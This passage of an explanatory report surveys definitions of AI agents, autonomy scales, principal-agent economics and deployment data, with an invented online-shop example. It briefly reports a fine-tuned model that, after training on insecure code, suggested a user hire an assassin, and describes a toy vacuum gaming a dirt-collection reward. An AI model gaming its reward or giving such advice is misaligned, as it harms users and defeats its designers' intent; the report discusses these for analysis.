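# Agency and autonomy in AI systems, and the limits of running them without human direction

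## Background: agents, tasks and settings

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner can be an agent, as can a program that reads customers' emails and pays refunds. Nearly all the agents that companies now sell run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and users increasingly let them work for long stretches without approving each action. Many engineers and economists expect this to work well where the range of situations is limited and results are easy to check, and to work badly elsewhere. Judging whether they are right requires some terms from computer science and economics.

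### Observing, choosing and acting

Discussions of agents usually start from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot might have cameras as sensors and motors as actuators. A software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, displaying things on a screen or sending packets. An agent's choice of action can depend on everything it has perceived so far, so a (usually enormous) table that pairs every possible history of observations with an action could in principle describe its outward behaviour completely.

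Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can suck, move left, move right or do nothing. Its rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Whether this is a good rule depends on how the designer keeps score. If the cleaner earns one point per clean square at each moment, with no penalty for moving, no other rule does better. If each move loses a point, the cleaner keeps losing points by shuttling between two clean squares. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt collected, the best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again. The goal comes from outside the agent, and the person who sets it can get it wrong even for a task this simple.

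The definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which "perceives" a sum and displays the answer. Russell and Norvig accept this. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Other writers define agents more strictly.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only continues text. It reads its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once, and adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a marker that ends its turn. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, lists two things such a model lacks: up-to-date information and any way to act on the outside world. Developers supply both by giving the model tools, which are functions described to it in its context window, such as searching a database or sending an email.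 To use a tool, the model produces specially marked text that encodes a request, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the context window. Every action passes through software that a developer controls, so the developer can add spending limits, logs and requests for approval there.

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this loop from coding agents to robots, with control flow that takes a few lines of code. On each turn, the harness, which is the software around the model, gathers the context. The model reads it and names the next action, then the harness executes the action and appends the result. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call. The robot version allows exactly one tool call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict, and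 the model needs to see each outcome before choosing again.

Under this convention, the model decides when the work is finished, and it may be wrong. Developers therefore often add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of turns. In *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic recommend that the agent get evidence from its environment at every step, for instance by running the code it has just written. They also allow for pauses where a human gives feedback. They distinguish agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of model and tool calls in advance. They prefer workflows for well-defined tasks and reserve agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, warning that an agent's errors can compound.

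An agent that works over days also needs memory that lasts from one session to the next, because its context window is temporary. *Memorix* describes a current practice in which the software loads files of standing rules in full before the loop begins, while ordinary files enter the context only if the agent opens them. An agent can therefore act without having read the relevant document, even when it has access to it.

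The model is only part of the agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents an agent as a pair made up of the model's parameters, θ, and its scaffold, Σ, which covers everything that instructs the model or connects it to the world. Together they determine how the agent behaves. If a shop gives a model read-only access to its orders in one system, and gives the same model a payment tool as well in another, it has two different agents, and the second can do much more harm.

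### Agency, autonomy and ability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a system is an agent, how much its users leave it alone, and whether it can do the work. Agency is the capacity to act toward goals, and it grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human direction or approval. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent may have a browser, a mailbox and a code editor but little autonomy, because it asks its user before doing anything.

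An agent's autonomy is also separate from its ability. A developer can require an agent with excellent test scores to consult its user before each action, and can let a fairly weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise automatically as models improve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a model is without specifying who is watching it and what it may do without asking.

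Automation is a broader term than any of these. It means a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do, with or without autonomy. For example, a dishwasher automates washing up without making any choices.

### Jobs, tasks and principals

Economists who study automation usually analyze jobs task by task, because machines tend to take over parts of jobs rather than whole ones. Airport kiosks print boarding passes, for example, but gate staff still rebook passengers who miss a connection. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call the task-based model the workhorse of the field. It represents production as a set of separate tasks, and economists use it to assess how readily a machine could replace or help the worker in each one.

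A single job can include many tasks. O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 15 for customer service representatives, a job nearly three million Americans held in 2022. Among other tasks, representatives check whether complaints are valid and settle them by exchanging goods, refunding money or adjusting bills. They also refer unresolved grievances to other departments and recommend improvements to products and packaging. The claim "AI can do customer service" is too broad to test against such a list, whereas "AI can issue refunds under a written policy" has about the right scope.

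Demirer and colleagues study how such pieces of work join up. They use "step" for what older models call a task, and "task" for a block of consecutive steps that has its own result and that a firm assigns as one unit. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose the human does the first and last steps, and AI does the three in between. If the human checks only the drafted report, nobody checks the data search or the analysis separately. The three middle steps then form a chain, meaning consecutive steps done by AI with a human check only at the end. In this model a human must always check an isolated AI step, so AI works unsupervised only inside a chain. How much work a person hands over at once therefore matters, as well as how hard each step is.

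The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The term comes from the economics of delegation, as when a client hires a lawyer or a shareholder relies on a manager. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply it to any consumer or business that deploys an AI agent. They expect people to delegate to AI for the same reasons they delegate to other people: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal would rather stay anonymous.

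The standard difficulty in delegation is the principal-agent problem, in which a human agent with his own interests shirks his duties and the principal designs contracts to stop him. With AI agents, Shahidi and colleagues add the difficulty of communicating the principal's preferences. The principal may be unable to state them, and the agent may misread those she does state. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the neighbourhood, the layout and many other things, and could not easily say how much of one she would give up for another. The economists expect that how hard preferences are to communicate will predict where people adopt agents.

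Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, find a similar gap during training, between the designer and the system. A designer can't specify rewards for every circumstance, just as a contract can't cover every contingency, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. A business that deploys someone else's model faces both problems, because it has to explain what it wants to an agent whose training it did not control.

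### The claim and its three senses

This report examines the claim that AI systems working without supervision succeed in narrow settings and falter in open ones. In a narrow setting, the range of situations is limited, the goals are stated, and someone can check the results. In an open setting, unforeseen situations arise, other parties react, and the goals or results are partly unstated.

*Intelligent Agents* contains an early form of the idea that the more restricted the environment, the easier the design problem. Russell and Norvig contrast a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, under constant lighting and with only "accept" and "reject" to choose from, with an automated taxi, which can meet an unlimited number of new combinations of circumstances. They wrote this before driverless taxis carried paying passengers, which is one good reason to test the claim again. They also recognized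 that software environments can be more complex than physical ones like the conveyor belt, since a program that picks news for readers while selling advertising works in an environment about as complex as the taxi's.

Hadfield and Koh give a more recent reason for doubt about open-ended settings. Researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security holes. The model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. A model's behaviour in the settings developers test can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

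The claim may concern what systems *can do*, what is *economical* to have them do, or what people *permit* them to do. One can test a claim about ability by having agents work in both kinds of setting and counting the successes. If the claim is about cost, a firm compares the expense of doing the work by hand with the expense of having AI do it and a person check it. An agent might handle an open task well and still not be worth using, because checking the result takes as long as doing the work. Anthropic notes that anyone can run a piece of software to see whether it works, while verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

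Evidence about permission is the easiest of the three to misread. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, and only one let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off test environment with strict automated checks. In the interviews, some teams reported more errors as tasks grew more complex, but teams also said they deliberately gave up capability to keep control, so the step counts are only partial evidence that agents broke down after ten steps. The survey also reached people largely through the researchers' own networks, and it describes 2025.

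Data from Anthropic suggest that in late 2025 and early 2026, users allowed AI agents less independence than the agents could handle. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would be expected to cause jumps, so part of the growth probably came from users giving the agent more freedom and attempting more ambitious work. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. The inference seems reasonable, although the figures cover one product and mostly one kind of work, and come from the company that sells the agent.

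### An invented example: a shop with two jobs to hand over

Imagine an online shop whose owner is considering leaving an agent alone with two jobs. The shop and all its details are invented.

The first job is handling refund claims. The shop has a fixed written policy of refunding damaged goods if the customer complains within 30 days of delivery. An order database records what each customer bought, when it arrived and what it cost. The shop caps each refund at $100 and can reverse a payment made in error. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the harness places the message and the policy in the model's context window, and the model requests the order record. In this example, the lamp cost $40 and arrived nine days ago. The model calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation and replies to the customer. The task ends there because the reply contains no further tool call. Anyone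 with access to the database can check the date and the amount in a minute. Some customers will lie about the damage, so the setting is not perfectly narrow, but a lie costs the shop at most $100. Anthropic's guide names customer support as a promising use of agents for similar reasons, and notes that several companies charge for their support agents only when a case is successfully resolved.

The second job is negotiating disputes with suppliers by email. A shipment of kettles has arrived three weeks late, and some have cracked lids. The owner wants money back and delivery before the holidays, and she would rather other suppliers did not hear that she tolerates delays. She has never written down how she would trade off these aims, and she may not know until she sees an offer. The supplier reads each message and adjusts. If the agent concedes in writing that the shop approved the packaging,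 the shop cannot reverse that concession through a payment system.

Human workers report a similar difference between the two kinds of work. O*NET OnLine's *Purchasing Agents, Except Wholesale, Retail, and Farm Products* lists tasks such as negotiating contracts and agreeing with vendors on what to do about defective goods. Half of the workers surveyed said they had a lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision, and 14% said their freedom was limited, compared with 30% in the entry for customer service representatives.

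Suppose the agent negotiates well. The owner may still have to read forty emails to find out whether it got her a good deal, and she could have written half of them in that time. Even if checking took only five minutes, she might not let the agent use her email, because the supplier would hold her to whatever the agent promised.

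## Deciding whether a system counts as an agent

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent includes pocket calculators. Most people who use the word mean something narrower, but they have never agreed on what. In their survey *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995) repeat computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings did not see this as much of a problem, since people could build useful programs without agreeing on a definition, but they worried that "agent" would become meaningless.

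Thirty years later, the disagreement remains. In January 2026, Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning AI built out of agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework of its kind. Singapore concedes in the framework that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and Anthropic conceded the same a month later. The choice of definition now has practical effects because it determines which systems a law or statistic about agents covers.

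### A checklist of properties

Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent, in the ordinary sense, as a computer system with four properties. It is autonomous, meaning that it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of communication language. It is reactive, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes. It is also proactive, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. They called this the weak notion of agency and meant it to be uncontroversial. A stronger notion, common among AI researchers, also describes agents in mental terms such as belief, intention and obligation.

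A smoke alarm is autonomous and reactive, but it does not meet the criteria for an agent because it never takes the initiative. A program that plans delivery routes overnight may pursue a goal very well, but it does not meet them either because it does not communicate with anyone.

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) restated the list as a definition, in which an agent is situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Flexible" covers the other three properties. The paper's examples of systems that fall short are more helpful than the definition. They include thermostats, even complicated control systems for nuclear reactors, and a small Unix program that shows an icon when email arrives. These systems all sense and act without human help, but not flexibly.

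MYCIN, an early program that gave medical advice, fails to qualify as an agent for another reason. All its information about the patient came from what a user typed in, and it could only give advice back, so it was not situated in any environment. A chatbot without tools is in much the same position.

The checklist depends mostly on the word "flexible" but gives no way to measure flexibility. Some thermostats learn when a household gets up and warm the house beforehand. That looks like a little initiative, but the definition doesn't specify how much is enough for a system to count as an agent.

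### Whether it pays to treat a system as an agent

Another approach is to consider whether thinking of a system as an agent helps anyone predict it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, illustrates this with a chess-playing computer. Someone who knows the program can calculate the next move by following its instructions, trusting that the machine works as designed. Dennett calls this the design stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, which is hopeless for a chess move but works well when the computer is unplugged.

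By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the design. An opponent's best hope was to assume that the machine had certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information (where the pieces stood), and then work out the most rational move. This method is called the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way.

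Dennett does not say that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The predictions are the same whether one calls what it has beliefs or an "information-store". The machine's opponent, the person redesigning its program and the person repairing it can each take a different stance toward it without contradicting each other, so no single stance is the correct one.

Almost everything would count as an agent if the only test were whether we could take the intentional stance toward it, describing it as having beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham objected that this description isn't useful, because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply. Wooldridge and Jennings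 therefore define an agent more strictly, as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a different restriction in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Only the animal's desire for food unites them. A simple thermostat does not qualify, because one mechanism explains every click of its switch.

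These tests make agency depend partly on what the observer knows, and some writers accept that. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post for AI safety researchers, recommends asking how far it makes sense to consider future systems agents, instead of arguing about whether they will "be agents". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that requiring them to settle every conceivable case destroys them for no good reason.

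Dennett stressed that intentional predictions assume a system is well designed for its goals, so they fail where the design is flawed. This limitation matters for anyone who plans to leave a system running unsupervised. For example, someone reasoning about what a sensible coding assistant would do could not have predicted that training one on insecure code would lead it to suggest hiring an assassin.

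### Reasons of the system's own

Many philosophers require more than predictability for agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the most common account and its rivals. In the most common account, an agent acts on intentions that come from its beliefs and desires. For example, a woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes the cup contains some. One rival account doesn't require a prior intention, since people catch falling objects and jump up to dance without planning to. Another separates simple agency, such as a dog eating when it is hungry, from a higher kind, such as a person's ability to ask why she eats under stress and make a rule for herself about it.

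Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply the common account to AI. They observe that AI systems are not known to have the kinds of mental states philosophers have discussed, and take this to suggest that AI agents lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency. They may well be right, but this test doesn't help distinguish agents from other machines, because until someone finds out which machines have minds, it gives nearly the same answer for a thermostat and the most capable coding agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out the mental-state requirement for the related reason that a robot can cross a room and carry out complicated, goal-directed tasks there without having beliefs about the room like a person's.

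A milder version requires only that the goals be the system's own, and most current systems do badly on this. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) write that people still set most of the goals. A passenger picks the destination or an engineer picks the coding task, and the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They don't treat this as disqualifying, because they describe agents by how far they have seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, expecting outcomes, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and a sponge larva both rank low on these capacities, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either has some claim to being an agent, whereas a grain of sand in a current has none. They also note that people don't usually count image classifiers as agents, because a classifier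 takes no action beyond predicting and categorising.

### Counting tools

People who measure agents need a definition they can apply to millions of cases. In its study of agent use, Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. This definition excludes chatbots without tools and anything that is not AI.

Customers send requests to Anthropic's models from software that Anthropic does not control, so it cannot reliably join those requests into whole sessions. Largely for this reason, it analysed individual tool calls, which it can see. As a result, a programming job with hundreds of file edits counts far more in the figures than a job that takes three actions. The sample of almost a million tool calls therefore describes agents' activity, but gives much less information about how many agents there are or what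 most of them are for.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) used a narrower definition, close to Schluntz and Zhang's, that also requires the model to direct its own process. In its example, a user asks Claude to file receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit and has no script for this situation, so it may stop and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy, then adjust its plan based on what it learns.

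A fixed workflow can count as an agent under one definition but not the other. Suppose a shop's software has a model read each customer's message, look up the order and draft a reply, always in that sequence. This system is an agent by the definition Anthropic used for counting, because it has a tool, but not by the later one, because it does not direct its own process. Anyone quoting a figure for "agents in use" needs to know which kind of system the figure includes.

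### Four properties in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, including Russell and Norvig's, and extract four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. Goal complexity is the difficulty of the goals a system can form or pursue, and generality is the range of roles and tasks in which it works well. They acknowledge that generality is not explicit in all seven definitions, but include it because it affects how widely a system's effects will spread. They divide each property into six grades. Other scales, such as the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, cover only autonomy.

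| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time | Minor impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
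| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | A complex goal, broken into subgoals | Several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
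| 5 | All tasks, without oversight or control | Comprehensive physical impact | Generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change in its environment and how much that environment matters. The environment may be a simulation, the world as reached through human intermediaries, or the physical world. If these are numbered 1 to 3 in that order, and minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact are numbered the same way, the grade is the sum of the two numbers minus one. A system that only observes gets zero in all three environments.

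Goal complexity is harder to define. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare it to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Having several aims at once adds complexity, as does a condition such as "achieve X without letting Y happen". One practical proxy is how long the same work would take a person. They also note that complex goals make a system harder to check. A tester can compare a document summary with one that a person wrote, but has no similar standard for judging a plan with many trade-offs.

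The scheme mostly classifies what sort of agent a system is, rather than whether it is one, but it sets two minimum requirements. An agent must pursue a goal and be able to influence its environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems, all old by the standards of late 2026: DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, from the 2010s; ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024; and Waymo's robotaxi as it was in early 2025. The last row of the table applies their scales to Claude Code and is not their work.

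| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude Code in 2026 | A.2 to A.4 | E.3 or E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 |

AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but people start the games and deal with technical faults, so it is classed as A.3. Its one goal is to win, which takes a long sequence of moves, and it can affect only the result of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 handles many kinds of request but needs a person to start each one and check the answer, and it affects the world only by influencing its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions. The Waymo car drives without human control, though it may request help in unusual cases. It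 has to balance safety, speed and comfort, and its mistakes can be irreversible.

The systems don't fall into a single ranking, because the car has the most autonomy of the four original systems but less generality than either language model. This fits the expectation that machines will first work alone where the range of tasks is small, but four hand-picked systems aren't enough to test it.

Claude Code is hard to place at a single level because its autonomy depends on how it is set up. By default, its user approves each action, which is A.2. If she turns on automatic approval and confines the agent to a test copy of her software, it can do the whole job there, which is A.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this when they say that an agent's profile changes with deployment.

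Efficacy is unclear because their three environments do not cover every case. An agent that deletes a live customer database is not acting in a simulation, through a human intermediary, or on a physical object. If such actions are classed as human-mediated, as they seem to be for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an intermediate impact rates E.3. If the rating should depend on whether the agent causes a lasting result without a human intermediary, E.4 is more accurate.

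The goal rating of GC.4 is well supported. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Current agents also often interpret vague instructions, which is half of what GC.5 requires, but people still set their overall goals. G.3 may be too low for the underlying model, which also writes, translates and analyses data, but the product is mainly for programming.

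### The economist's agent

In economics, "agent" describes a relationship between two parties, in which the agent acts for a principal, while in computer science it describes a system and its surroundings. Raji and Bashir find both uses in the literature on governing agentic AI, where some writers mean a system that pursues a goal independently and others mean the agent of a particular principal.

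An agent's own interests cause trouble mainly when he also knows something the principal doesn't. Suppose a landlord pays a builder by the day to fix a damp wall, so the builder would rather the job ran long. After three weeks the wall is still damp, and the landlord can't tell whether he dawdled or the wall was worse than it looked. Her ignorance would do much less harm if they wanted the same thing, and if she could watch everything, she could refuse to pay for the dawdling.

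A system can be an agent in one sense and not the other. Most computer scientists consider a chess program an agent, but when it plays against its owner it hardly acts on his behalf, since its goal is to beat him. A junior clerk who files papers exactly as his employer tells him is the employer's agent but has almost no autonomy.

A coding agent fits both senses, although it is doubtful whether it has interests of its own, as the economist's agent does. Training may have given it aims that nobody intended. Even if the agent has no reason to dawdle, its user has the same information problem as the landlord. When she comes back to sixty edited files, she doesn't know what the agent did to them, and finding out may take her all afternoon.

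Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest borrowing from the law of agency, which has long set rules for what an agent must disclose, how far its authority extends and when it may delegate to a subagent. The rules on delegation are already relevant, because Claude Code can hand parts of a job to other copies of the model working in parallel.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the tests to a simple thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot without tools and a coding agent. The row of grades uses AlphaGo's grade for the chess program and ChatGPT-3.5's for the chatbot.

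| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Plain chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the four properties (Wooldridge and Jennings) | No: takes no initiative | Doubtful: its moves are its only communication | No: waits for each message | Yes |
| Is situated, autonomous and flexible (Jennings and colleagues) | No: not flexible | Doubtful, for the same reason | No: acts only through its user | Yes |
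| Is worth predicting from goals and information (Dennett) | No: the mechanism is simpler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts for reasons, from mental states (Mitchell and colleagues) | No | Not known to | Not known to | Not known to |
| Has tools and directs their use (Anthropic) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four grades (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1 | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | A.2 to A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.4, G.3 |
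| Acts for a principal with other aims or less information (economics) | No: nothing to hide | Only if it plays for someone | As an adviser at most | Yes |

The coding agent passes every test except one, which no machine is known to pass. So the choice of definition rarely changes whether the systems companies now sell as agents count as agents. Most of the disagreement is about simpler systems.

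The chess program and the chatbot are the hardest to classify because each has something the other lacks. A chess program pursues a goal against resistance but communicates only by moving pieces. The chatbot can discuss any topic, but it stops after every reply and leaves all action to its user. A test is more likely to favour the chess program if it emphasises goals, and the chatbot if it emphasises conversation or breadth. The chatbot's classification is also the easiest to change. If a developer connects it to a mailbox and lets it decide when to send a message, it moves to the right-hand column without any change to the model.

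The thermostat gets an efficacy grade of E.3 because it has a minor impact on a physical environment. That is the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with control of a computer, and two grades above AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy grades heuristics and say the weights may need adjusting, and this case supports them. Physical impact is a poor measure of the harm a system can do when so much of what people own is in databases and bank accounts.

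### The objection that agency is not in the machine

All of these tests except the economist's and, in part, Dennett's look for agency in the system. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think this is a mistake. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, and that it comes with being answerable for what one does. In their view, agency is not a quantity, so it makes no sense to say that AI systems have more of it each year. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying uncritically on AI researchers' definitions.

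Timaite and Castelle checked whether six definitions from the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's and Wooldridge and Jennings's, covered flexible behaviour (controlling one's actions, composing them toward an end, anticipating how others will react) and accountability (others' praise or blame, entitlements, obligations). All six covered control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation and obligation, and none included praise and blame. The finding is fair, but leaving out accountability is a fault only if accountability belongs in the concept of agency, which is the point in dispute.

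Their practical worry is that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent may find it easier to blame the product instead of itself. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether it could truly answer for its actions, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one back. Since such questions sounded absurd, they were sure that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". Raji and Bashir cite KPMG figures showing that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. The prediction was wrong if judged by deployment, but it may have been right by their own test, since nothing in those figures suggests that anyone had begun to hold the programs responsible.

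The usual reply is that a working definition doesn't have to settle any of this. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI has genuine agency, but they still define an AI agent as software that can make context-specific plans in environments that are not fully predictable. Read literally, this includes a plain chatbot that writes a travel itinerary, since the definition requires only the plan. They base their argument on "agent" and "autonomy" and leave the question of "agency" to philosophers. Anthropic didn't have to settle that question either, because it needed only to count tool calls.

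The reply is sound, but only within limits. How people talk about a program does not change whether it can send an email without anybody clicking "approve", and a person deciding whether to leave the program alone needs to know if it can. Timaite and Castelle's own example of socially granted agency also relies on such facts. California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate, and regulators can hardly make those decisions sensibly without looking at how the cars behave.

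The objection still holds for blame, however. None of the tests in the table determines who should pay when a system does damage, and a program that passed them all would still not be answerable for anything. If an online shop's refund agent wrongly turns down a customer, she will complain to the shop.

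## Grading how autonomous a system is

The owner of an AI agent needs to know how much it will do on its own. This should be a matter of degree, and several people have proposed scales for it. A preliminary difficulty is that "autonomous" has two meanings in AI, and a system can have a great deal of autonomy in one sense and none in the other.

### Independence from people, independence from the designer

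So far, autonomy has had its everyday meaning of operating without human direction, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes from robotics.

Russell and Norvig define autonomy differently in *Intelligent Agents*, where an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations. An early edition gives the example of a clockmaker who somehow knows that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands six hours at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence seems to belong to the clockmaker. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig acknowledge the everyday meaning, "not under the immediate control of a human", and call their own sense stronger.

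Neither kind of independence implies the other, so "stronger" is a little misleading. A chess program that looks up every move in a prepared table needs no supervision, yet Russell and Norvig give it no autonomy because its designer worked out every move beforehand. A robot vacuum cleaner might learn where dirt collects but wait for its owner to press a button before it enters each room. It would have some independence from its designer but very little from its owner.

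Anyone who leaves a system alone should care about both how well it runs unsupervised and how well it adapts when something changes. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times if the caterpillar keeps being moved. Nobody supervises the wasp, and her routine works until someone interferes with it. Such rigidity does little harm in a narrow setting, where a designer can foresee most of what will happen.

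Language-model agents are hard to classify under Russell and Norvig's definition of autonomy. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries something else is relying on its own observations. However, the model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it keeps what it has learned only if the software saves notes. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson labels language-model systems "by no means autonomous", beside a diagram of their origins in human culture and in guardrails that engineers design and train. That is a fair point about where their behaviour comes from, but it doesn't help a shop owner find out whether her agent will send an email without asking, which is the kind of question most grading scales are for.

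### What is left for the user to do

One way to grade a machine's independence from people is by how they divide the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, included a ten-level scale that is an ancestor of today's scales. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a human does everything by hand at the lowest level, and at the next the computer offers a full set of options.

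*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels, each named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and only the way it and the user interact changes.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | Control the user needs |
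|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes code | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and split it; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which areas to explore further | Giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
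| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own data and stops only for things like a password or a sign-off | Approving consequential actions, and choosing which ones count |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

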